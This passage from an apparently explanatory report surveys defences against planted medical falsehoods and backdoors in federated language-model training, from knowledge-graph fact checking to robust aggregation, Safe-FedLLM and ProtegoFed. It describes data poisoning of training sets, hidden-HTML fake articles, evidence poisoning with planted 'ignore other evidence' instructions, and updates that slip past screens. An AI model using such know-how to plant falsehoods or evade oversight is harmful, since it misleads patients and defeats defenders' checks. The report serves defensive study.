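Zhou and colleagues' system, FAITH, finds the shortest chain of links between the subject and the object and scores the claim as follows:

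score = S / ( Σ_i e^(100·c_i) / u_i + 1/u_last )

S is the average similarity between the relations along the chain and the relation in the claim. The sum has one term for each entity between the subject and the object, and c_i measures how central that entity is in the whole graph. A chain that passes through several entities, or through a very general one such as "disease", so counts for less. The values u_i and u_last measure how closely the type of relation in each link is associated with the claimed type. For a direct link, the sum is empty and the score is S · u_last. Scores range from −1 (strong contradiction) to 1 (strong support).

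The result for the insulin sentence depends heavily on how similar the software rates "treats" and "can cause". Methods that represent words as vectors often place opposites close together, because opposites occur in similar sentences. The comparison could therefore miss a short but dangerous error.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on language models' answers, not on training text. Twenty British clinicians rated answers to 16 medical questions. The system's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.696, compared with 0.081 for BLEU-4, an older measure based on overlapping words. The clinicians also marked the most incorrect claim in each flawed answer. The system identified these claims with a precision of 0.65 (the share of its choices that were right) and a recall of 0.59 (the share of marked claims that it found), for a combined average, or F1 score, of 0.62. In 83.6% of the flawed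 answers, the marked claim was among the five that the system scored lowest.

Judging by these results, the system could help a human reviewer decide where to look first, but it would be too unreliable to delete text on its own. FAITH averages the scores for single claims to rate a whole answer. A training filter would have to use the single scores instead, because one planted sentence among fifty accurate ones would hardly change the average.

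Any graph has gaps, and the results depend heavily on how a system treats them. The version of UMLS that Zhou and colleagues used holds 3.4 million concepts and more than 23 million relationships, but some claims mention things it does not include. FAITH labels these claims "unverifiable" and leaves them out of the score. *TrumorGPT* (Hang, Yu and Tan, 2025), which checks health rumours, instead treats claims with a missing link as usually untrue.

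*MedRAGChecker* (2026) reports that a sparse graph can make a checker count more claims as false, largely through false contradictions. With a graph that covered 62.7% of the entity pairs in the claims, the share of one medical model's claims counted as false rose from 14.6% to 27.3%. With a graph that covered 94.2% of the pairs, the share fell to 13.5%. A filter should therefore treat a missing link as missing evidence, not as a refutation.

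The alternative is to retrieve passages from guidelines, journals or textbooks and have a language model read them. Passages keep conditions that a three-part statement drops, such as "at half the usual dose" or "except in children". In the earlier kidney failure example, the dose might determine whether the claim is true. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, controlled comparisons show that ordinary passage retrieval does at least as well as graphs when a single passage can settle the question, and that graphs help when the checker has to join several facts. The paper's own system uses paths in a graph to select passages but shows the judge only the original text. This seems the better design for a training filter, because a reviewer can read the evidence behind each rejection.

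### A poisoning experiment that standard tests missed

Alber, Oermann and colleagues published the best-known test of a knowledge graph against planted medical falsehoods in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They simulated an attack on the Pile, a public dataset that many developers have used to train language models. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that they generated 150,000 false medical articles within 24 hours. They then replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation, which increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%. The 2,000 articles used in this attack cost five US dollars to generate.

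Human assessors, whose work a later section covers, judged the harm. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that summarises the study, standard language benchmarks did not reveal the harm because the poisoned models' scores stayed the same. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, another review, concludes that developers cannot rely on benchmarks as their main safety signal and should compare outputs with biomedical knowledge bases.

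Unlike the 250-document backdoor of Souly and colleagues, these falsehoods needed no trigger, and models learned them despite accurate text about vaccines. The training was again centralized, so the result doesn't show how much averaging would weaken the effect in a federation.

Alber and colleagues' defence checked medical statements against the relationships in a biomedical knowledge graph. It caught 91.9% of the harmful outputs, with an F1 score of 85.7%, so about four out of five flagged passages were harmful. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where Oermann works, the defence runs almost in real time on consumer-grade hardware.

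The experiment tested the screen on what finished models wrote, not on documents before training. It would probably perform worse on training documents, which are longer and more varied than a model's answers. They include case histories, old textbooks, and articles that quote a false belief to correct it. A checker that extracts "insulin treats low blood sugar" from "Some relatives wrongly believe that insulin treats low blood sugar" would reject a useful warning.

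Planted passages are also rare. Suppose a hospital screens a million passages, of which 100 are false. With a recall of 91.9%, the screen finds about 92 of them. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 10,000 accurate passages, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. The 1% rate is illustrative, but any rate near it would leave reviewers checking mostly false alarms.

The check has to run on the text that the model will train on. Oermann's team showed how an attacker could use invisible HTML to hide a fake article in a web page, such as a fabricated study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia. A curator viewing the page in a browser would see nothing wrong, but text-extraction software might still collect the article.

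### Why copies do not count

Agreement among sources is stronger evidence the more independent the sources are. Suppose a reviewer starts with odds of 1:4 that a claim is true (a 20% probability), and each report of the claim is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by four.

new odds = old odds × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1/4 × 64 = 16

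Three independent reports therefore raise the odds to 16:1, a probability of about 94%. If all three are copies of one report, the second and third would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, so each multiplies the odds by one. The odds are then 1/4 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 1, or 1:1, a probability of 50%. A reviewer who counts the copies as separate reports will put the probability at about 94% instead.

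Deliberate planting makes the problem worse because the factor of four assumes that the truth of the claim affects whether the report appears. An attacker would publish the article whether or not the claim was true, so the factor for that article is one and the odds stay at 1:4. Three articles by the same attacker, each with its own wording and byline, look like independent confirmation but also leave the odds unchanged.

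Software can recognise some copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tests a detector that checks whether a news report adds new names or quotations. The detector recognised most articles that a language model had reworded. With it, the share of reworded false claims that an AI judge accepted fell from 67% to 41% when the detector's misses were independent of each other, and to 14% on real articles. However, the detector recognised only 17% of ordinary reports derived from a common source, and an attacker can weaken it by inventing details.

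Even a good duplicate detector can fail when an article has many copies. If it misses one copy in ten at random, its chance of recognising all nine duplicates is 0.9⁹, about 39%. One missed duplicate looks like a second source, and in the calculation above it would raise the odds from 1:1 to 4:1. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* recommends evidence from outside the text, such as news agency credits, the ownership of outlets, publication times and shared errors. It also cautions that even ten independent reports can repeat the same mistake.

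Medical research has a form of this problem because one clinical trial often leads to several papers. Reviewers who follow the Cochrane Handbook, a guide to writing systematic reviews, are supposed to link all reports of the same study. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tested language models as medical fact-checkers and found that they gave too much credit to several publications from one trial. As the title suggests, a model may recognise that papers share a trial and still weigh them incorrectly.

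Often the overlap is only partial, as when two hospitals study different patients but use the same faulty laboratory test. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) covers such cases by calculating exact probabilities for four degrees of dependence between reports and comparing them with language models' estimates. In the example above, a partly dependent report would multiply the odds by something between one and four. A reviewer will rarely know the exact figure but can avoid using four by default.

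*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a claimed source changes how much weight models give to a statement, even when the attribution is unverified. An attacker can therefore gain influence just by writing "according to the World Health Organization". The filter should take the source from the participant's provenance record rather than from the document's own claims. The same work warns that AI agents that share a model family or a document collection may supply much less independent information than their number suggests, so a hospital that asks three such systems for a verdict cannot assume it has three independent checks.

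In federated training, some duplicate documents go unnoticed because participants don't see each other's data. If four of ten participants have collected the same false article, each one's filter will find only one copy. If a coordinator asked how many participants had evidence for the claim, four would say yes. Only comparing their sources would reveal the common origin, and some participants may want to keep their sources secret.

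### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence services can rate a source separately from a particular claim it makes. Under the Admiralty system, NATO forces give each report a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the claim's credibility.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
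| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability unknown | 6 | Truth unknown |

A false guideline that an intruder has slipped into a respected hospital's files might be graded B5, because the source is usually reliable but the claim contradicts almost everything else. A reviewer should look into this conflict, but a single combined score could hide it. An anonymous post that independent sources confirm would be graded F1, and a filter that looked only at the source would wrongly discard it. For a reader's comment under a news article, the letter grade should be based on the commenter, who is usually an F, and not on the publisher.

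The Admiralty system would give the military alliances that Lee and colleagues discuss a source-review procedure that intelligence staff already know. It doesn't assign probabilities to the grades, so the allies would still have to agree which combinations of grades to admit. They might, for example, require a second reviewer for anything below C3. Grading also depends on judgement, so two allies may grade the same newspaper differently.

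### A filter at every participant

The coordinator can't read the documents, so each participant has to run the check on its own premises, usually with its own copy of the knowledge graph or document library. The *MedSNIP* checker sends its queries to Google and to PubMed, an index of medical research, but a query based on a patient's notes or an intelligence report could reveal some of the information that federated training is supposed to protect.

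*FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested local filtering in a federation. The researchers used the judgements of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, to train one with 25 million that can run on a phone. Each participant passes its training examples through the small classifier before local training. When the classifier flags a request as unsafe, the software marks a polite refusal as the preferred answer and the original answer as the one to avoid.

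The experiment had ten participants, two of which took part in each of 100 rounds, and 40% of the roughly 16,000 training prompts were harmful. Before this training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model complied with 10.8% of openly harmful requests. Afterward, it complied with 30.8% without the filter and 14.0% with it. Simply deleting the flagged examples lowered the rate only to 25.6%.

FedDetox targets toxic content, and its results on truthfulness were weaker. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the model scored 45.8% after training on clean data, 33.9% after training on the harmful mixture, and 38.9% with the filter, so the filter recovered less than half of the loss. The classifier examines the request but not the answer, so a planted falsehood could pass if it answers an innocent question such as "What treats low blood sugar?" With 25 million parameters,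 the classifier is also unlikely to be able to judge whether a medical answer is correct.

Zhu and colleagues' better result with replacements suggests that a participant could replace the insulin sentence with a correct one instead of deleting it, giving the model contradicting evidence to learn from. Nobody has shown that this works for planted facts in a federation. It would also make every mistake more harmful, because an error in the reference would end up in the training data of every participant that used it.

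Zhu and colleagues assume that participants are honest and don't know that their data contain harmful text. A dishonest participant can switch the filter off. Local checks therefore protect against false public sources and some tampering by intruders, but not against a participant that wants to plant the claim.

### New findings, disputes and misleading truths

References go out of date, and Hang and colleagues describe keeping knowledge graphs current as a continuing challenge, especially in fast-moving fields such as public health. If a regulator approves an old drug for a new group of patients in June, a hospital that still uses January's graph will reject accurate reports of the approval. *HealthContradict*, a study of conflicting biomedical evidence, notes that both knowledge and misinformation change rapidly during medical crises. At such times, a filter may have trouble distinguishing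 honest new findings from planted claims.

One remedy is for the hospital to set a new claim aside until independent evidence appears, and to check older claims against the references valid at the time. Waiting makes the model slower to learn about a new danger, such as an unexpected side effect, so a person should be able to release urgent material early. The participants should also agree on which version of the reference to use, because otherwise one hospital may remove a sentence that another trains on.

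Some questions have no settled answer. Medical studies and guidelines often disagree, which is why *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* has a separate verdict for conflicting evidence. A filter that accepts only the majority view removes legitimate disagreement, including minority positions that later turn out to be right. A participant can keep both sides if each text names its source. For example, "The European guideline recommends the drug, while the American one advises against it" is true whichever guideline is better. This works only if the disagreement is real, and an attacker who publishes enough false studies can make a settled question look contested.

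Text can also mislead without containing a false statement. Hang and colleagues note that fact-checking often focuses on explicit claims and misses framing and manipulated context. During the Australian bushfires, a post could truthfully have said that police had taken legal action against 183 people and then described the damage done by arson. Each sentence would pass a check, but many readers would conclude that police had charged 183 arsonists. Splitting a text into separate claims makes this harder to catch, because the misleading impression comes from how the sentences are combined. A checker could test the conclusion a reader would draw from the whole passage, but two reviewers might well disagree about what that conclusion is.

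### When the evidence is false too

An attacker who can place a false article in the training data may also be able to place one where a fact-checker looks for evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, measured how much this harms automated fact-checkers. They collected 638 claims on politics, health, science and other subjects, gave each checker three documents per claim, and replaced none, one, two or all three with poisoned versions. The checkers had to choose one of six labels, from "true" through "half true" to "false", or "uncertain".

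The table gives the percentage of correct labels for the simplest method, in which the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the documents and made a single judgement.

| How the attacker made the poisoned documents | None poisoned | One of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote persuasive false text | 52.7 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 11.6 |
| Wrote documents aimed at a chosen false verdict | 52.7 | 39.3 | 37.9 | 14.7 |
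| Changed key facts in real documents | 52.7 | 39.2 | 30.4 | 8.8 |
| Added instructions to ignore other evidence | 52.7 | 47.5 | 37.8 | 1.9 |

Even with clean evidence, none of the four methods tested reached 54%. That figure understates how well the checkers work, because many errors were between neighbouring labels such as "true" and "mostly true". The fall after poisoning is more worrying. Averaged over both language models and all four methods, edited versions of real documents caused the largest drop. They keep the style and apparent source of the original and change only a name, a number or a causal relation.

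More elaborate methods did not solve the problem. One splits a claim into separate facts and checks each. With clean evidence, it used about four times as many tokens per correct answer as the single judgement. Its accuracy fell from 46.2% to 28.8% when one of the three documents was persuasive but false. Another method builds arguments for and against the claim before deciding. On GPT-5.4, a single edited document reduced its accuracy from 51.7% to 9.2%. A third method, which assesses the evidence in stages, resisted planted instructions well, but not edited documents.

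Giri and colleagues found a similar pattern with a detector that looks for signs of tampering in retrieved documents. It caught all the documents with planted instructions, 53.3% of those with an added contradiction and 20% of those with subtle false qualifications. It caught none of those in which the attacker had swapped a name or number. Each test had only about 15 poisoned samples, so the exact percentages are uncertain. On a second dataset, the detector was right 73% of the time, below the 85% it would have scored by labeling every sample clean.

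Comparing documents did help in one of Giri and colleagues' tests. In a small library of 40 rules for writing secure software, the detector caught 58.3% of the swapped names and values because the altered rules conflicted with others in the library. But only 29.2% of its alarms were correct. The check also added 14.7 seconds per sample, so a million checks would take one machine 170 days. They expect graphics processors to cut this to less than two seconds per sample, or about 23 days for a million checks.

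These experiments concern systems that look up evidence when they answer a question. A participant preparing training data has an advantage over them because it can choose its references in advance and keep them separate from newly collected pages. If it uses the same web crawl for both references and training data, a false article may be used as evidence for itself. A hospital could instead use a fixed library of guidelines and textbooks, record a hash for each file, and require two people to approve every change. But if all ten participants rely on the same library, an attacker who alters one entry can cause errors in every filter at once.

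## Can a poisoned update be recognised by its numbers?

A coordinator can often recognise a crude attack from the numbers in an update. A false claim about a single subject is harder to spot, because it may change an update by less than the normal variation between honest participants' updates. The document checks described so far run on each participant's own premises, so a dishonest participant can skip them. Screening updates is the first check the coordinator can run itself. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. The tests of the two recent language-model defences covered here used harmful instructions and backdoors, but no false facts.

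### What the coordinator can measure

An update can contain millions of numbers, even for a small adapter. The coordinator can treat them as an arrow and measure its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. A participant that multiplies its update by ten makes the arrow ten times longer. The coordinator can also compare the directions of two updates using the cosine, which UTrace uses to compare gradients and which falls to −1 when the directions are opposite. It can also measure the distance between two updates, which depends on both length and direction. If the same participants return every round, as organisations usually do, the coordinator can check whether one of them keeps deviating in the same way.

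These measurements compare an update with other updates, or with one the coordinator has computed itself, so every rule depends on an assumption about what the coordinator can trust. They don't show whether a claim is true. Most rules also require the coordinator to see individual updates, which secure aggregation would hide.

### The rules that current defences build on

Researchers developed the basic rules between 2017 and 2020, and current defences still borrow from them or use them for comparison. The work began with a proof in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) that averaging gives no protection against even one dishonest participant. Suppose one of ten equal participants knows the other nine updates and wants the average to be U. It sends ten times U, minus the sum of the other nine, which makes the average exactly U. In computer science,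 a "Byzantine" participant is one that may send anything at all.

**Norm clipping** limits the length of each update. The coordinator chooses a bound C and replaces an update Δ by

Δ′ = Δ · min(1, C / ‖Δ‖)

where ‖Δ‖ is the length. Updates shorter than C stay as they are, and longer ones shrink to C without changing direction. The rule does not assume that any particular number of participants are honest. However, each dishonest one among ten can still move the average by up to C/10 in every round. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) reports that clipping considerably limited the backdoor attacks known at the time, in tests on handwritten characters. The same work leaves open whether an attacker who takes part in many rounds could do better within the bound.

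**The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean** treat each parameter separately. To compute the median, the coordinator takes the middle of the participants' values for that parameter. To compute the trimmed mean, it removes the k largest and k smallest values and averages the rest. Both methods work only if most participants are honest. The trimmed mean also requires k to be at least the number of dishonest participants, so with ten participants it can handle at most four dishonest ones.

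Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved how well these rules work when all honest data come from the same distribution. They also found a limit that no rule can beat. If m participants hold n records each and a share α of them is dishonest, the error is at least of the order of

α/√n + 1/√(nm)

The first term is the error caused by dishonest participants, and it does not shrink as more participants join if the dishonest share stays the same. The second term is the usual error from having limited data, which does shrink as participants are added. The result covers strongly convex problems, which are simpler than training a neural network.

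**Krum** chooses the update that lies closest to its neighbours. With n participants, of whom at most f are dishonest, the coordinator gives update V_i the score

s(i) = Σ ‖V_i − V_j‖²

and adds up only the n − f − 2 updates nearest to V_i. The update with the lowest score becomes the change to the shared model. Krum ignores distant updates because two dishonest participants could otherwise cooperate. One would send an extreme update that drags the centre of the group away, and the other would send an update at the new centre. The proof requires 2f + 2 < n, so ten participants may include at most three dishonest ones. A later variant in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) tolerates any number below half, which means four out of ten.

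Choosing a single update wastes everyone else's work, so practitioners often prefer Multi-Krum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof of Multi-Krum's robustness in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

**FLTrust** compares participants with a small dataset of the coordinator's own. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the coordinator collect around 100 clean examples and compute its own update g₀ from them in every round. A participant's trust score is the cosine between its update g_i and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative:

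TS_i = max(0, cos(g_i, g₀))

The coordinator rescales all updates to the length of g₀ and averages them, using the trust scores as weights. FLTrust therefore doesn't need an honest majority, but it assumes that the coordinator's examples are clean and resemble the participants' data. In one test, 60% of the participants were dishonest and colluded, and the model still misread only 4% of handwritten digits. In the same series of tests, an attack designed for Krum raised the error of a model trained with Krum from 10% to 90%. Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on image and motion-sensor classifiers, mostly against attacks that lower overall accuracy.

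### A kidney clinic and a false contribution

Suppose seven clinics train a shared model, and each update has only two numbers. The first is how far the update moves the model on common illnesses. The second is how far it moves the model towards the false claim that a drug is safe for patients with kidney failure, and a negative value means a move towards the true answer. Five ordinary clinics rarely see patients with kidney failure, so their second numbers scatter around zero by chance. The sixth is a kidney clinic that sees almost no other patients. The seventh is dishonest and trains on false documents, but its second number is only 1, the same as for two of the ordinary clinics.

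| Clinic | Common illnesses | False claim | Length | Krum score | FLTrust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −1 | 4.1 | 15 | 0.97 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 4.1 | 11 | 0.97 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 7 | 1.00 |
| D | 6 | −1 | 6.1 | 15 | 0.99 |
| E | 6 | 1 | 6.1 | 11 | 0.99 |
| Kidney clinic | 1 | −5 | 5.1 | 152 | 0.20 |
| Dishonest clinic | 5 | 1 | 5.1 | 8 | 0.98 |

For Krum, the coordinator assumes that one clinic is dishonest and scores each update by adding up its squared distances to the four nearest updates. The dishonest clinic's squared distances are 1 to B, C and E and 5 to A, which gives 8, the second-best score. The kidney clinic's score is by far the worst. For FLTrust, the coordinator's own examples include no kidney patients, so the update it computes from them is (5, 0).

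The next table shows the combined second number under each rule. A negative result moves the shared model towards the truth.

| Rule | Combined movement on the false claim |
|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.57 |
| Norm clipping with C = 5 | −0.56 |
| Median | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, removing one value at each end | 0 |
| Krum, which selects clinic C | 0 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging the six best scores | +0.17 |
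| FLTrust | 0 |

The plain average moves the model towards the truth because the kidney clinic's evidence outweighs the false contribution. Multi-Krum discards the kidney clinic's update, keeps the dishonest clinic's and moves the model slightly towards the falsehood. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum also lose the kidney clinic's correction, while FLTrust reduces the correction's weight so far that the false contribution cancels it. Clipping does well here only because it barely changes either clinic's update. The two updates have exactly the same length, so clipping can't separate the false one from the honest one.

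A stricter threshold would not help, because the coordinator would have to exclude every other clinic except C before excluding the dishonest clinic by its Krum score. More rounds might help a little. If the ordinary clinics' second numbers vary independently by about 1 from round to round, their averages over 25 rounds will vary by only about 0.2, so a clinic that stays at 1 will stand out, but a kidney clinic that stays at −5 will stand out five times as much.

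Better reference data would help more. If the coordinator's examples included enough kidney patients to make its own update (4, −3), the kidney clinic's trust score would rise to 0.75 and the dishonest clinic's would fall to 0.67. The combined movement would then be −0.66, better than the plain average. But the coordinator would have to know in advance that kidney patients mattered, and a language model covers far more subjects than 100 examples can.

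A false claim is even harder to detect in a real update because the update contains so many other numbers. Suppose honest updates have a million parameters, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two of them then averages about two million, with a standard deviation of about 2,800. An attacker who shifts 100 parameters by three standard deviations each adds only about 900 to that squared distance, which would barely change Krum's score.

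### Why differing data cause both kinds of error

The proofs for Krum, the median and the trimmed mean assume that honest participants draw their data from the same distribution. When they do, a large deviation is good evidence that something is wrong. Clinics with different patients break this assumption. The coordinator then has to either accept a wider range of updates, which leaves more room for a poisoned one, or keep the range narrow and exclude honest participants.

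*FL-Defender* (Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer, 2022) reports that existing defences work less well when participants' data differ. Multi-Krum often flags honest updates and accepts poisoned ones. The median and trimmed mean also get worse, because they discard most of the information. The paper adds that targeted attacks are easier to hide in large models, where small changes to many parameters can go unnoticed. The survey *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2022) lists differing data first among the reasons detection is hard, followed by the coordinator's lack of raw data to check against.

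Another group of rules, including FoolsGold, treats close similarity as suspicious. These rules are meant to catch an attacker who controls several participants, because those participants' updates tend to resemble each other more than honest ones do. They can also wrongly penalise honest participants with similar data, such as two children's hospitals. A coordinator that used both approaches could penalise the kidney clinic for being too different and the children's hospitals for being too alike.

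Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer respond by examining only a classifier's last layer, where they expect a targeted attack to leave clearer traces than in the update as a whole. They assume at most 20% of participants are attackers. The two language-model defences discussed next also examine a small part of the model.

### Safe-FedLLM: a classifier trained on adapter updates

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, train a classifier to recognise harmful updates, so the coordinator does not have to compare participants with each other. They work with LoRA, a common type of adapter that consists of two small matrices, A and B. The product of these matrices is added to the weights of a layer. Before the federated training starts, the researchers simulate honest and malicious participants and record how matrix B changes in the model's first layer. They scale each record to length 1, which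 leaves only its direction, and fit a simple linear classifier called a probe:

s = σ(a · x + c)

Here x is the scaled change, a and c are the values the probe learns, and σ turns the result into a probability. The system counts an update as malicious if s is at least 0.8.

Tao and colleagues built three versions. Step-Level applies the probe after each step of a participant's local training and bases the participant's weight on how many steps look harmless, with recent rounds counting for more. Client-Level applies the probe only to the final update of each round and averages the results over the rounds the participant joined. Shadow-Level applies it to a second adapter, which each participant trains but which never enters the shared model. All three multiply the participant's usual share of the average by its weight. If the average weight in a round falls below 0.2, the coordinator skips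 the round.

The second adapter solves a problem with the other two versions, Step-Level and Client-Level. As the shared model changes, honest updates become less like those the probe was trained on, and its classifications become less precise. Step-Level and Client-Level therefore freeze each participant's weight after round 20, so a participant whose documents became contaminated in round 30 would keep the good weight it received earlier.

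The main experiment had ten participants, three of them malicious, with 500 examples each. Training ran for 100 rounds, with three participants in each round. The malicious participants trained on harmful requests with compliant answers, and the honest ones trained on ordinary chat logs. The next table gives one of several safety scores. This one uses pattern matching to judge the finished model's answers to harmful requests, and higher scores are better.

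| Method | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no malicious participants | 90.8 | 97.7 |
| Plain average | 51.7 | 60.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.5 | 60.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2 | 72.9 |
| Best of the seven earlier defences tested | 61.7 | 80.6 |
| Step-Level | 88.9 | 70.4 |
| Client-Level | 84.4 | 69.0 |
| Shadow-Level | 91.9 | 97.9 |

On Llama, all three versions did far better than the seven earlier defences, which included Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and FoolsGold. On Qwen, only Shadow-Level clearly succeeded with this combination of datasets. Step-Level and Client-Level scored below Multi-Krum, although they did better on other datasets.

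Tao and colleagues report detection rates for Llama when 20 to 50% of participants were malicious. Shadow-Level detected at least 99.3% of the malicious updates and wrongly flagged at most 0.6% of the honest ones. Client-Level detected all of the malicious updates and wrongly flagged 2.5 to 17.2% of the honest ones. Step-Level detected at least 97.1% of the malicious steps and wrongly flagged 4.8 to 18.3% of the honest ones. Client-Level's percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 60 updates, the number three participants would send in 20 rounds. A rate of 2.5% would then mean one wrongly flagged update out of 40 honest ones.

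All three versions lengthened training from 2 hours 35 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. The most accurate one also doubled the graphics memory needed, from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes, which participants would have to provide. Participants also train the second adapter themselves, so the coordinator has to trust that each of them used the same documents for both adapters.

The probe achieved these rates under conditions that limit its use. The team trained it on examples from the same datasets that supplied the attacks, though not on the exact examples used in the test. It also needs every participant to start from the same initial adapter values, and it may work poorly on a different language model without retraining. In each test the honest participants drew on a single collection of chat logs, so the false-positive rates are weak evidence of how often the probe would wrongly flag a clinic whose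 patients differ from everyone else's.

Tao and colleagues did not test false facts. Harmful examples teach a model to comply with many kinds of request, and this broad change may well push different updates in a common direction. False facts have no obvious direction in common. A network learns that insulin treats low blood sugar in much the same way as it learns that insulin treats high blood sugar, and nothing in the mathematics identifies the first claim as false. A coordinator could train a probe on updates that contain known falsehoods, but whether it would detect a new falsehood is an open question.

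### ProtegoFed: poisoned examples among honest participants

*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a case in which comparing participants is almost useless. All participants are honest, but outsiders have slipped poisoned examples into the data that each of them collects. The poison affects every update, so none stands out. *ProtegoFed* therefore searches for suspicious examples inside each participant's data, with a little help from the coordinator. It does this once, before the first round.

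1. Each participant computes a gradient for every training example, as in UTrace, but only for matrix B of an adapter in the model's last layer.
2. It converts each gradient with a discrete cosine transform, the same kind of calculation that JPEG uses to separate the coarse and fine patterns in an image.
3. It reduces the results to two dimensions, groups similar examples into clusters and sends the centre of its largest cluster to the coordinator.
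4. The coordinator groups these centres in the same way, takes the largest group and sends its centre back to everyone.
5. Each participant adds this common centre to its own examples, repeats the clustering and trains only on the cluster that contains the centre.

The transform helps because a backdoor trigger leads many different inputs to the same output, and networks learn such a simple pattern sooner than they learn varied answers. According to Zhao and colleagues, the difference shows up in the coarse, low-frequency part of the gradients. The common centre helps a participant whose data is so heavily poisoned that its largest cluster is the poisoned one. If the clusters are poorly separated, the participant keeps all its data, which protects clean datasets from unnecessary deletions.

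In the main tests, 25 participants trained a language model to answer questions, and 10% of each participant's examples were poisoned. The team used four question-answering datasets and four types of trigger, including inserted words and a biblical writing style. In all 16 combinations, ProtegoFed reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero and found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples. It also eliminated the backdoor in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

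The eight existing defences did much worse. With inserted trigger words on the WebQA dataset, the backdoor worked 98.1% of the time without any defence, 96.8% with Krum, 97.3% with the median and 97.1% with the trimmed mean. GraCeFul, a method designed for central training, was usually the best of the eight. It removed the backdoor completely on one dataset, but in this WebQA test the backdoor still worked 79.7% of the time, because each participant had too few examples for GraCeFul to separate the poisoned ones reliably.

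Zhao and colleagues do not give a false-positive rate, but one can calculate it from the recall and the F1 score. In the hardest main test, with several triggers in different parts of the input, the system found 92% of the poisoned examples with an F1 score of 82.7%. This means about a quarter of the examples it deleted were clean, or roughly 3% of all clean examples. The paper's running text gives different figures for this dataset and attack, which would mean about a third of the deleted examples were clean. With the smallest model, on another dataset, almost half of the deleted examples were clean, or about 9% of all clean examples. When the data contained no poison, the filter lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

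The whole filtering procedure took about 13 seconds, around 1% of the training time, and it shortened training overall because less data remained. Even when 40% of the participants were malicious and reported false centres, the honest ones found 99.5% of their own poisoned examples. But a malicious participant can skip filtering its own data, so the researchers combined ProtegoFed with a separate screen for updates. The filter also fails when poisoned examples outnumber clean ones at every participant.

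These results concern backdoors and may not apply to false facts planted without triggers, which Zhao and colleagues did not test. When they linked the same trigger to four different outputs, making the poisoned examples less uniform, the filter found only 62% of them. This did little damage because the trigger worked less than 1% of the time even without a defence. A planted fact does not depend on a trigger, so the examples a filter misses could still do damage. Many questions about a drug can lead to the same false answer, as in a backdoor, but questions about a true fact also lead to one answer. The filter might therefore miss the false fact, or delete a large group of accurate examples on the same subject.

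The filter might also delete good records from a kidney specialist at a general hospital. If the hospital's rare cases form their own cluster, far from the common centre, step 5 removes them. It is hard to tell from the experiments how often this would happen, because each test divided a single question-answering dataset among the participants, and the harder settings mainly varied how much poison each participant held.

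The two defences also use different layers of the model. Tao and colleagues use the first layer, whereas Zhao and colleagues found only 28% of poisoned examples with the first layer and 100% with the last. The methods measure different things, so the results do not contradict each other. They do suggest that different attacks leave their clearest traces in different parts of a model, and that a screen designed for one attack may miss another.

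### Screening for false claims in practice

*ShadeEdit* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to targeted misinformation, a simulated attack that changed a federated language model's answers on chosen topics. The attack had an average success rate of 99.5% against eight robust aggregation rules, so an update's acceptance by such a rule is poor evidence that its content is true. The figure describes one attack under experimental conditions and does not measure how often real attackers succeed, or how well such an attack would get past provenance checks or questions put to the finished model.

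Clipping still makes sense because it takes little computation, stops participants from multiplying their influence and excludes no one. Automatic exclusion is harder to justify when organisations have different data. Suppose nine honest participants and one dishonest one each send an update in every one of 100 rounds, and the screen has a false-positive rate of 7.5%, within the range for Client-Level. The screen will wrongly flag about 68 of the 900 honest updates. If these false alarms are spread evenly, each honest participant receives seven or eight, so a dishonest one that the screen flags in almost every round is easy to identify. But if most of them fall on the kidney clinic, its record will look much like the attacker's.

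The coordinator can temporarily reduce a flagged participant's weight and ask what explains the difference. A kidney clinic can point to its patients, show its dataset list and let an auditor inspect the files. If the explanation is sound, the coordinator can restore the clinic's full weight and add some kidney cases to the reference examples. This takes staff time and may require access to confidential records, but it avoids silencing the participant best placed to contradict the claim. In a network of phones, the coordinator has nobody to ask, so it can only limit unusual updates or accept them.

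## Can updates be checked if they must stay private?

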